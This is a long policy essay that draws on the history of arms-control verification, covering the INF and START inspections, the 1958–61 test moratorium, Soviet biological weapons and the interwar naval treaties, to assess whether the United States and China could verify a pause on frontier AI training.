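Outsiders can find a large data centre, but they would need its owner's cooperation to learn what its chips are doing. Rivals have sometimes given each other this kind of access to very secret sites. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory, and a Soviet team lived beside an American one. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, still has no standing inspection system. The reasons for this difference bear on whether the United States and China could inspect each other's data centres.

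### How inspectors checked the INF Treaty and START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that the United States eliminated 846 missile systems and the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846.

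As a first step in the checks, the treaty required each side to list all its missiles, launchers and support buildings and to update the list every six months (Reagan Library, 1987). Missiles had to be at a listed site or in transit, and no journey could last more than 25 days. If the Americans found a single banned missile anywhere else, they would have evidence of a violation without counting the whole Soviet force. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that such lists help even when a country lies in them, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. A registry of AI chips would work in the same way.

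Each side also watched the other with satellites, and the treaty forbade both to interfere with these satellites or hide missiles from them. Up to six times a year, either side could ask the other to open the roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles, a type the treaty did not ban. The host had six hours to bring the missiles into the open and had to leave them there until 12 hours after the request.

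Inspectors then checked the first lists, making 114 American and 31 Soviet inspections in July and August 1988, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history (Harahan, 1993). Afterwards each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. But they could visit only the sites on the lists, and each country had to look for hidden missiles with its own intelligence.

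The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk needed closer inspection because it had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to Harahan's history, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railway wagons. The SS-25 had an extra stage, and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer. Up to 30 Americans could watch the gates day and night and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant. They measured the wagons and had the right to scan any that could hold an SS-20, using a machine that showed the missile's length and diameter. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and look inside.

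The Soviet Union received matching inspection rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. Four or five hundred vehicles passed through its gates each week, and Soviet inspectors could stop and measure any large enough to carry a Pershing motor. The United States no longer made a missile that could be confused with a banned one, so the treaty included Magna mainly for reciprocity.

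The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended these methods to long-range nuclear weapons. According to Baker, its main additions were that each type of missile had to have features inspectors or satellites could recognise, and that the two countries had to share the data missiles transmit during test flights, with 11 exceptions a year. The host country escorted the inspectors, checked their equipment and supplied some of it. Either country could also suspend almost the whole system in a crisis by dispersing its forces, because neither would let inspections make its weapons easier to destroy. The successor treaty, New START, dropped resident inspectors, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

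### How well did close inspection work?

Baker reviews three groups of nuclear agreements: limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure, but weaker systems have failed. The IAEA's older safeguards, which concentrated on sites that countries had declared, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

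This record is good, but it is limited because few countries are known to have attempted serious cheating under the strongest systems. Inspection may have deterred others, or they may not have wanted to cheat. Baker finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the INF Treaty, START and New START. The United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, and the treaty lapsed in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The right to inspect had ended about 13 years before the accusation, so the case is evidence about American intelligence, which Baker tentatively judges to have been adequate, but we can learn almost nothing from it about inspectors.

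Baker is conditionally optimistic about verifying rules on large-scale AI training, which inspectors would check through mechanisms built into the chips. Governments would have to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than inspecting nuclear material, for which the IAEA budgeted around $150 million in 2022. If he is right, inspection would be cheap, which matters because the length of the pause in Gan's model depends heavily on the cost of monitoring.

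A later RAND estimate by Baker and colleagues showed that replacing existing chips would be the expensive part. Baker's conclusion assumes that engineers first develop an affordable way to check a chip without revealing what it computes. He also warned in 2023 that governments would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was still a low priority for them.

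### Can verification be scored?

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. One group produced the scores at a two-day event in April 2026, where about 60 specialists and students worked with a database of treaties at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, Sweden.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
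| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on surveillance flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The score combines six features of an agreement. It gives the most weight to the number of checking mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. It gives less weight to how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover, and to whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them. The independence of the inspectors and the rules on satellites and other national technical means count least.

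Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception, with a low score even though it covers very dangerous weapons. Wan and colleagues think politics explains such cases better than danger does. They attribute the high scores of the American-Soviet treaties to "political symmetry", meaning both sides had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them.

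*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines who does the checking, using 99 mechanisms from 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties use their own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, since hundreds of countries cannot easily organise inspections of one another. All ten clauses against interfering with satellites and similar means of monitoring are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. A pause between the United States and China alone would therefore have good precedents for using American and Chinese inspectors. If the pause had to include many more countries, it would probably need its own inspectorate.

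A pause on frontier AI would also be harder to agree on. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Cold War arms control was easier because only two superpowers had to consent. An AI agreement between two governments could still cover most of the world's compute, but they would need help from other countries that make chips or host data centres.

The scores are useful for showing that strict verification is unusual and that danger alone does not produce it, but they are less useful for ranking treaties. Wan and colleagues chose the weights and provide a tool for readers to change them, so the five-point difference between START I and the INF Treaty means little. The scores also measure what a treaty provides for on paper, which may differ from what inspectors do or find.

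A low score also doesn't mean that cheating would go unnoticed. The SALT I agreement of 1972 had no inspections because satellites could count missile silos and inspectors would have added little. For an AI pause, we would want to know the chance of finding a secret programme in time to respond, and counting verification mechanisms doesn't measure that. The database also leaves out the treaties that governments failed to sign, which are the best evidence of what makes inspection unacceptable.

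### When access exposes weaknesses

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) focuses on the secrets that monitors might learn, which Gan's model leaves out. An agreement has to let each side see enough to be confident that the other is complying, but not so much that it gains an advantage in a war or an arms race. For example, inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

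Their model first asks whether an agreement could work without inspectors. A country will keep to one if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that foreign intelligence notices one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves the two sides compared with having none, G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught, k is the cost of the programme, and δ, just below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

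Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. These numbers are invented. Ignoring the discount, the cheater expects to gain 4 and lose 1 + 9τ, so intelligence must notice at least a third of such programmes to deter cheating. If the programme costs nothing because the country already has the equipment, that share rises to 44%. An AI programme on existing chips would be close to this second case.

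Intelligence is sometimes enough to verify a treaty. When it isn't, inspectors may be able to verify it, but they may also weaken the country that admits them. If they weaken it too much, no level of access will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman find all three outcomes in the historical record.

Between the world wars, Britain, the United States and other powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so only inspectors could have checked a limit, and Britain refused to admit them. British leaders feared that inspectors would see how few weapons Britain had, and that France would then doubt British promises to defend it.

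The INF Treaty is an example of an agreement that inspections made possible. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to a single production plant and a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had been protecting bureaucratic habits more than military power. Both sides could now accept inspection because it exposed less, even though the Americans knew that it might miss some violations.

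Iraq shows how the same problem can mislead the side that asks for access. In the years before the 2003 war, the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect the regime, while American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. During an AI pause, a government that keeps inspectors out of a military data centre might be training a forbidden model or protecting its codebreakers, and its rival could easily assume it was cheating.

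### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies to explain why this problem is worse for some than for others. It finds that two properties matter. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on the equipment's appearance, how a country develops and deploys it, and how quickly civilian equipment can become a weapon. The second is how widely the technology is used, because an inspector looking at a common technology will see many unrelated secrets.

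| | Few uses | Used throughout the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian use | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on intelligence or limited access |
| Hard to tell | Nuclear technology: needs intrusive inspection, which countries can accept | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

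Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", where inspectors need to see a great deal and seeing it does the most harm. Biotechnology has both difficulties. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Besides the technology itself, disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls helped to defeat an inspection system for biological weapons.

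The researchers relied on their own judgement to sort the technologies, and they already knew which ones governments had managed to control. Still, the two properties are a reasonable way to classify an AI data centre, and both place it in the dead zone. Inspectors verifying a pause would have to separate permitted from forbidden computing, which is harder than separating military from civilian sites because only the software differs. The same building may also serve hospitals, banks, AI researchers and an intelligence agency.

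In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) puts AI compute somewhere between missiles and biotechnology because a large training cluster is a big industrial installation. But that only makes the site easier to find.

Governments can partly change how easy a data centre is to inspect and how many secrets an inspection would reveal. Switching chips off, or limiting the connections between them as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would make it easier to tell what a site is doing. Governments could also move secret computing to separate sites, so that inspectors at commercial data centres would see fewer secrets. But the separate sites would be the obvious places to cheat, and the parties would still have to agree on how to check them.

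### Three inspections a year or seven?

Even when both sides accept inspectors, they have to decide how many visits are enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic stations could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

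They also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's wording, and they never reached a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. Daley uses the episode to illustrate an argument by Nancy Gallagher, a historian of verification politics, that "adequate" verification is a political choice. Instruments and evidence narrow the options, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

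A simple calculation shows why science could not settle the matter. Suppose that stations record 100 unexplained tremors in a year, that six of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. With three inspections, they have a 17% chance of visiting at least one test site. With seven, they have a 36% chance. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery was enough to deter cheating, so a government that reasoned in this way would reject three and accept seven. A government that wanted a 90% chance would need 32 inspections and would reject both offers. (The numbers of tremors and tests are invented. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.)

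A country could also make a nuclear test harder to detect by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the tremor. This technique, called cavity decoupling, was physically possible, but it was uncertain how well it would work in practice, or whether a country could dig the cavity and contain the explosion without being detected. Opponents of a test ban assumed that cheating would be easy and considered any remaining chance of it unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. The two sides had real technical disagreements, but the evidence did not settle how much risk of cheating a treaty could tolerate.

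Coe and Vaynman dispute how much weight domestic politics deserves, arguing that hawks can block agreements only because neither side will allow monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the hawks. The 1963 case gives some support to each account. Moscow had a reason to keep the number of inspections low, because they offered opportunities for spying. But it had already agreed to admit foreign inspectors three times a year, so fear of exposure had not ruled out inspection. The remaining disagreement over the number looks more like bargaining over acceptable risk.

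The same argument is likely to arise over AI. Negotiators would have to decide how small a secret training run monitors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. As with cavity decoupling, opponents and supporters of a pause could both be right about the facts. An opponent could cite the hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out as proof that nobody can verify a pause, while a supporter could reply that monitors might discover such a site before it caught up.

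### How the problems could feed each other

Daley argues that these difficulties make one another worse in AI. A country that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

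AI could speed this up because it helps the monitors as well as the cheater. Even a plain record of when chips were busy might reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are, especially if an analyst combined it with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. A country would also have to worry that better AI could later extract more from records it had already handed over. Improved analysis could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even while making cheating easier to detect.

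Daley describes an agreement more modest than a pause, in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let each other monitor it, but could both keep developing AI. He assumes that both want to avoid surprises and that neither expects a short lead to last. He concedes that if a lead could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to take part. A pause would require more verification than this agreement, in the circumstances where he expects countries to be less willing to provide it.

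His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn. The system should pass on as little as possible, because inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't see are not enough. The inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Before anyone relies on the system, experts should test how much it leaks when someone questions it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data.

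Some arms inspections confirmed a fact without revealing the secret behind it. The scanner at Votkinsk showed a missile's dimensions without the missile being opened. In New START inspections, the host put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. These methods worked because inspectors needed only a simple fact, a length or a number, that was easy to separate from the secret. The claim that a data centre trained no frontier model is more complicated. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it remains conjecture that filtering would hold up against a hostile government. Filtering also would not limit what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

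He also proposes that a trusted panel test possible ways of cheating before negotiations reach their final stage, and publish its conclusions but not the methods. This would make it harder for opponents to bring up a new hypothetical way to cheat whenever agreement seemed close, but only if both governments trusted the panel.

Daley argues for his feedback loop from history and does not measure it. The INF negotiations suggest that governments can reverse it. After its first demands failed, the United States asked for less access, which reduced the fear of espionage on both sides, and they reached an agreement. But the United States could accept some undetected cheating because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the military balance, whereas one hidden AI programme might change it during a pause.

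### Must such a system take decades?

Anthropic argued that earlier verification regimes needed decades to build infrastructure and trust. The INF Treaty supports this only in part. In the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Reagan called the treaty the culmination of six years of negotiations. Most of the work on inspection happened near the end of that period. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States presented a draft treaty with a full verification system on 4 March 1987, and by July the Soviet Union had accepted data exchange and on-site inspection in principle. The two leaders signed the treaty in December.

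The inspectors were ready almost as quickly. Reagan ordered a new inspection agency in January 1988, and its first teams landed in Moscow on 1 July, 16 months after the Americans presented their draft. Much of the equipment came later. At Votkinsk, the inspectors first stayed in a hotel, and the building from which they would run their monitoring equipment did not arrive until January 1989. They began with patrols and simple measurements, which supports Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system.

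But the two countries had a long history with verification. The United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years. Both had used satellites to check earlier treaties, and a 1986 agreement had already let small teams inspect military exercises in Europe. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and China have no comparable history of inspecting each other's data centres.

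The ban on nuclear tests took much longer. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has still not entered into force, but its network of about 300 monitoring stations is running and has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Scientists and engineers could therefore build a working system before governments had settled the political questions. Daley wants similar joint testing for AI, in short cycles that governments or unofficial groups could begin now.

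Trust seems to have been less necessary than Anthropic suggests. In September 1987, three months before Reagan signed the INF Treaty, his advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), thinks their doubts may have helped. Governments sign nothing when they are sure a rival will cheat, and see little need for a formal treaty when they are sure it will cooperate. When political change makes a hostile rival harder to predict, an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with close monitoring. On this view, Washington and Beijing would not need to trust each other to begin, but each would have to think the other might comply.

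Finding inspectors could take longer for AI than it did for missiles. The American inspection agency borrowed officers and linguists from the armed forces and hired a contractor to run its equipment at Votkinsk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect the rules for inspecting AI to need constant revision, because AI changes substantially every six to 24 months. The inspection procedures for chemical weapons, by comparison, have largely held since 1997.

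The INF inspectors also had an easier technical task, because they could do much of it with tape measures and cameras. Counting chips would be almost as simple, but the Oxford report found that dependable checks on what the chips are doing are years away. Even if an inspection system for AI took only the 16 months that the INF system needed, that would be most of the pause in Gan's main example, which holds for less than 19 months. Governments that wanted inspectors in place from the first day of a pause would have to start building the system well before they agreed to stop.

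## What happened when rivals stopped without inspection?

Governments that cannot wait for an inspection system can stop first and argue about inspections later, or do without them. The great powers did this with nuclear tests from 1958, with biological weapons from 1972 and with large warships between the world wars. Each time, one country cheated or quit, and declassified documents, testimony and historians' work now show roughly what it gained.

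### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

On 22 August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. He might renew the suspension each year if the talks made progress. Ogle (1985), a former head of weapons testing at Los Alamos, writes in his declassified history, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, that Khrushchev agreed to the talks but not to a moratorium. Soviet scientists kept testing until 3 November, then stopped too. The pause was informal, and either country could end it at any time.

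Nuclear explosions in the open air were hard to hide, but in early 1961 an American expert panel generally agreed that a careful country could test underground or very high up without being detected. The physicist Edward Teller told the public that the Soviet Union had been testing underground all along, while Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, saw no convincing evidence of it. When the Soviet foreign minister asked his American counterpart, Dean Rusk, whether he believed the accusation, Rusk answered that it was hard to know, because a negative is always hard to prove. The doubt reduced support for the moratorium even without proof of cheating. In a Gallup poll that July, Americans favoured resuming tests by more than two to one.

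France had not promised to stop testing, and on 25 April 1961 it exploded its fourth bomb in the Sahara. The Soviet negotiator in Geneva had already accused the United States and Britain of dragging out the talks to give their ally time, and had hinted that France might be testing on their behalf. He now warned that more French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume its own. The French tests were probably more an excuse than a reason, but a pause between two governments does leave an ally of one of them free to carry on and share what it learns.

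In an estimate dated 7 September, American intelligence analysts judged that Moscow had probably decided in late July to resume nuclear testing, but that work at the test sites had already been under way for many months (U.S. Department of State, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, 1961). Soviet designers wanted to test warheads for missile defence, among other things, and Khrushchev wanted to look strong in the dispute over Berlin. The analysts also thought that in the spring, Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame.

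The United States was hedging as well. By August 1961 it had built eight or ten underground sites in Nevada that could take a full-scale test, in the name of readiness, earthquake research or studies of weapons effects. The White House also asked for a standby test plan that month, according to the document list in the U.S. Department of State's *August 1961*. But officials feared publicity and had not authorised new shafts, and they had not yet ordered cable for the instruments. The United States had also disbanded its Pacific test organisation and dismantled most of the site there.

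Moscow announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. In 65 days the Soviet Union carried out 45 tests, 14 of them above a megaton. The largest, at about 50 megatons (Ogle's history uses an older estimate of 63), is still the biggest bomb any country has exploded. This was an open breakout, since the Soviet government announced its decision. The preparations were secret and took many months, but the moratorium did not forbid them. Other governments had two days' notice of the tests.

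President John F. Kennedy first joined Britain in offering a ban on atmospheric tests. After two more Soviet explosions, he announced on 5 September that American tests would resume underground, and the first took place two weeks after the Soviet series began. This speed was partly luck, because the weapons laboratories had kept their test crews together on related projects, such as nuclear rockets and the use of nuclear explosives for digging. Nobody had kept the Pacific crews together in the same way, and atmospheric tests there did not resume until 1962. That June, a missile meant for a high-altitude test exploded a minute after launch and scattered debris over its launch island. The high-altitude series ended in November, 14 months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

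The Soviet Union therefore got a long run of atmospheric tests that the United States could not match for months, but it did not gain a lasting lead. The analysts thought it very unlikely that new designs could become working weapons in time to matter in the next few months. The United States was also far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the weapons it tested in the Pacific in 1962 mostly performed well.

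The moratorium had a drawback that nobody could see at the time. Four of Ogle's colleagues, who finished his book after his death, write that later tests exposed faults in weapons the laboratories had certified without testing. They believe that a longer moratorium would have left a large part of the American stockpile in serious trouble by the mid-1960s. All four knew Ogle through weapons testing and argue against a test ban, which is reason to discount their view somewhat. But if they are right, the first country to resume testing also gets an earlier chance to find mistakes in its own weapons.

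They also describe how quickly the country forgot the episode. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned atmospheric tests in 1963, American military leaders insisted on staying ready to resume them promptly. The Air Force kept special aircraft and crews for this, but the programme had effectively expired by 1975.

### Biological weapons after 1969

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons worldwide, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition. Leitenberg (2014), a historian of the Soviet programme, notes in his statement to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and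 its provisions for on-site verification. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.

Without inspectors, neither side could check much. The United States really had stopped its biological weapons programme, but it could not prove this to people inclined to doubt it. It let journalists watch it destroy its weapons, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former weapons laboratories that the National Cancer Institute was taking over. The delegation's leader complained that the visit had been superficial. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet security officers kept assuring scientists in secret laboratories that the American programme continued. Senior intelligence officials probably knew better but may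 not have passed this on.

The FBI and the Army had been feeding Moscow false reports about American weapons research through a double agent. After Nixon's announcement, they used him to claim that the United States was secretly continuing that research. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the deception ended that summer. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision.

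At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Distrust of the Americans was one reason, but Zilinskas attributes much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology was far behind the West in genetic engineering, and Ovchinnikov seems to have thought that only a military purpose would get it funded. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten medicines but that one weapon would get full support, though the remark may be apocryphal. Part of the pressure to cheat came from scientists who wanted laboratories, whereas game theory usually treats a country as a single player weighing gains and risks.

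Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a new organisation that looked civilian but took orders from the military. Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, told Congress that as its deputy head he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that more than 60,000 people had been involved in the whole programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme, which is hard to reconcile with Alibek's figure of 40 for Biopreparat alone. Leitenberg also describes at least seven or eight plants kept in reserve for wartime, which together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

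The best early clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the laboratory but had no right under the convention to inspect the site. It could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American experts disagreed for years about the cause. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

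*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, confirms that Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only from scientists who fled. The first, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, 17 years after governments had signed the convention. Alibek followed in 1992. The delay shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. If each of 10,000 staff had even a 0.5% chance of reporting in a given year, there would be about 50 reports a year. The Soviet state told most of its scientists only what their own work required, and the true reporting rate must have been far lower.

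Discovery did not end the programme either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as 15 times. Gorbachev denied it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and promised to stop, but he left the officers who ran the programme in their posts. That September, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, then let the negotiations fail. Three of the laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, the government has gone back to saying the Soviet work was purely defensive.

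The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme for two decades after the United States stopped, and it took the lead. Alibek estimates that the Soviet programme was about five years behind the American one before 1969 and says it was by far the most sophisticated in the world afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* also reports that no other known programme came close.

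The Soviet Union gained little from its lead in biological weapons. Leitenberg found that its bombs and spray tanks could reach Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska. He found no evidence for reports of a biological warhead on long-range missiles. The weapons might have killed enormous numbers of people in a European war, but that war never happened. They had no deterrent value in peacetime because, as Zilinskas points out, the Soviet Union could not admit to having them.

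### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. The treaty capped smaller warships at 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, according to the U.S. Navy's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Navies responded by building cruisers up to the cap, and a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set totals for cruisers as well. The table uses the tonnages in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

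| | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 |

Foreign observers could count the warships in a harbour but not weigh them. The treaties limited a ship's standard displacement, its weight with crew, guns and ammunition but without fuel. The 1930 text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, counts even the crew's provisions towards a submarine's weight. To check the figure, a rival would have needed the builder's plans or the right to go aboard, and it had neither. Intelligence helped more with the bargaining than with checking ships' weights. American codebreakers read Japan's cables during the Washington talks, so American negotiators knew the worst terms Japan would accept.

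Japan used the lack of inspection to cheat, and Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, calls the cheating extensive. The best-known example is the Mogami class of cruisers, which Japan declared at 8,500 tons but which weighed considerably more. Other countries also broke the rules, sometimes openly. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* reports that France went over its limit, then by a further 35,000 tons in December 1936, less than three weeks before the treaty expired. The French government dismissed Britain's objections.

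Japan could gain only a limited advantage by understating the weight of its ships. Japanese planners believed they needed 70% of an enemy's strength to win in their home waters, according to Naval Gazing (2019). The 1930 treaty gave them 60% of America's heavy cruiser tonnage. Making every heavy cruiser 10% heavier than declared would have raised the real share to about 66%, and reaching 70% would have required an excess of about 16% per ship. Cheating on this scale makes individual ships better armed or protected, but it does not produce a second fleet, which spies would have seen in the dockyards.

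Japan's larger break was public. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936, which gave its rivals two years' warning, and it refused to sign the next agreement. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how officers on the Naval General Staff turned against the Navy Ministry's policy of accepting limits, a dispute that peaked over the London treaty.

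Japan's decision to leave the treaty turned out to be a mistake. Naval Gazing argues that the treaty had allowed Japan far more tonnage, relative to the others, than its economy could have supported in an open race, as American shipbuilding in the 1940s showed. The officers who thought the limits were holding Japan back didn't see that they held its rivals back more. A follower in an AI pause could make the same mistake if the leader had much more compute, because ending the pause would free the leader too.

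### Did any of them gain a lasting lead?

Soviet biologists came closest, overtaking a rival that had stopped and staying ahead for about two decades. The West got no timely warning, and it escaped harm because the lead was worth so little. The United States had given up biological weapons partly because it saw little military use for them, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The Soviet nuclear tests and the overweight Japanese cruisers gave smaller advantages, which the other side could counter with its existing industry. Rivals also had time to respond, because engineers needed years to turn a test result into a deployed missile or a keel into a battleship.

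Three cases are a small sample, and we know about them because the secret came out or the government announced what it was doing. Some successful cheating has probably stayed hidden, but the hidden successes should mostly be small. If a secret programme had given a country a decisive advantage over a great power, other countries would probably have noticed the result, even if they never found the programme.

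### Would a secret AI programme gain more?

Soviet biological weapons lost most of their peacetime value by being secret, but a secret AI model would lose much less. Its owner could use it for espionage or research without going to war or admitting that it existed, and the benefit could grow the longer it stayed secret. Keeping such a model secret for 17 years, or even two, would therefore be far more dangerous.

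An AI programme could also produce results sooner. A model is ready for use shortly after training ends, whereas the Soviet Union could not turn its 1961 tests into new weapons within a few months. Daley points out that if the other side discovers the training run after the developer has trained and copied the model, it gains information but no warning. Stopping the programme would not eliminate the model. Yeltsin could at least order the destruction of anthrax stocks, but no inspector could be sure of having found every copy of a model.

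Nuclear weapons would probably limit what an AI leader could do, just as they limited the value of a biological arsenal. A nuclear-armed country that fell behind in AI could still threaten to retaliate against an attack. Daley doubts that the comparison fully holds, because some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting rough parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race for a lasting AI monopoly may not allow such a balance. How much nuclear weapons would limit the leader depends partly on whether advanced AI could find or disable nuclear forces, which nobody knows. Even if it couldn't, the leader could gain a great deal in espionage, trade and weapons research without provoking a nuclear threat.

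The Soviet programme grew enormously but found few new directions, which suggests that a follower may struggle to innovate once it takes the lead. Leitenberg writes that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already discernible in the American programme before 1969. In 1990, after nearly two decades of work on genetic engineering, the Soviet stockpiles still contained only conventional strains. This fits Gan's picture of a follower that slows down once it has nobody left to copy, although AI systems that could do original research would weaken the comparison.

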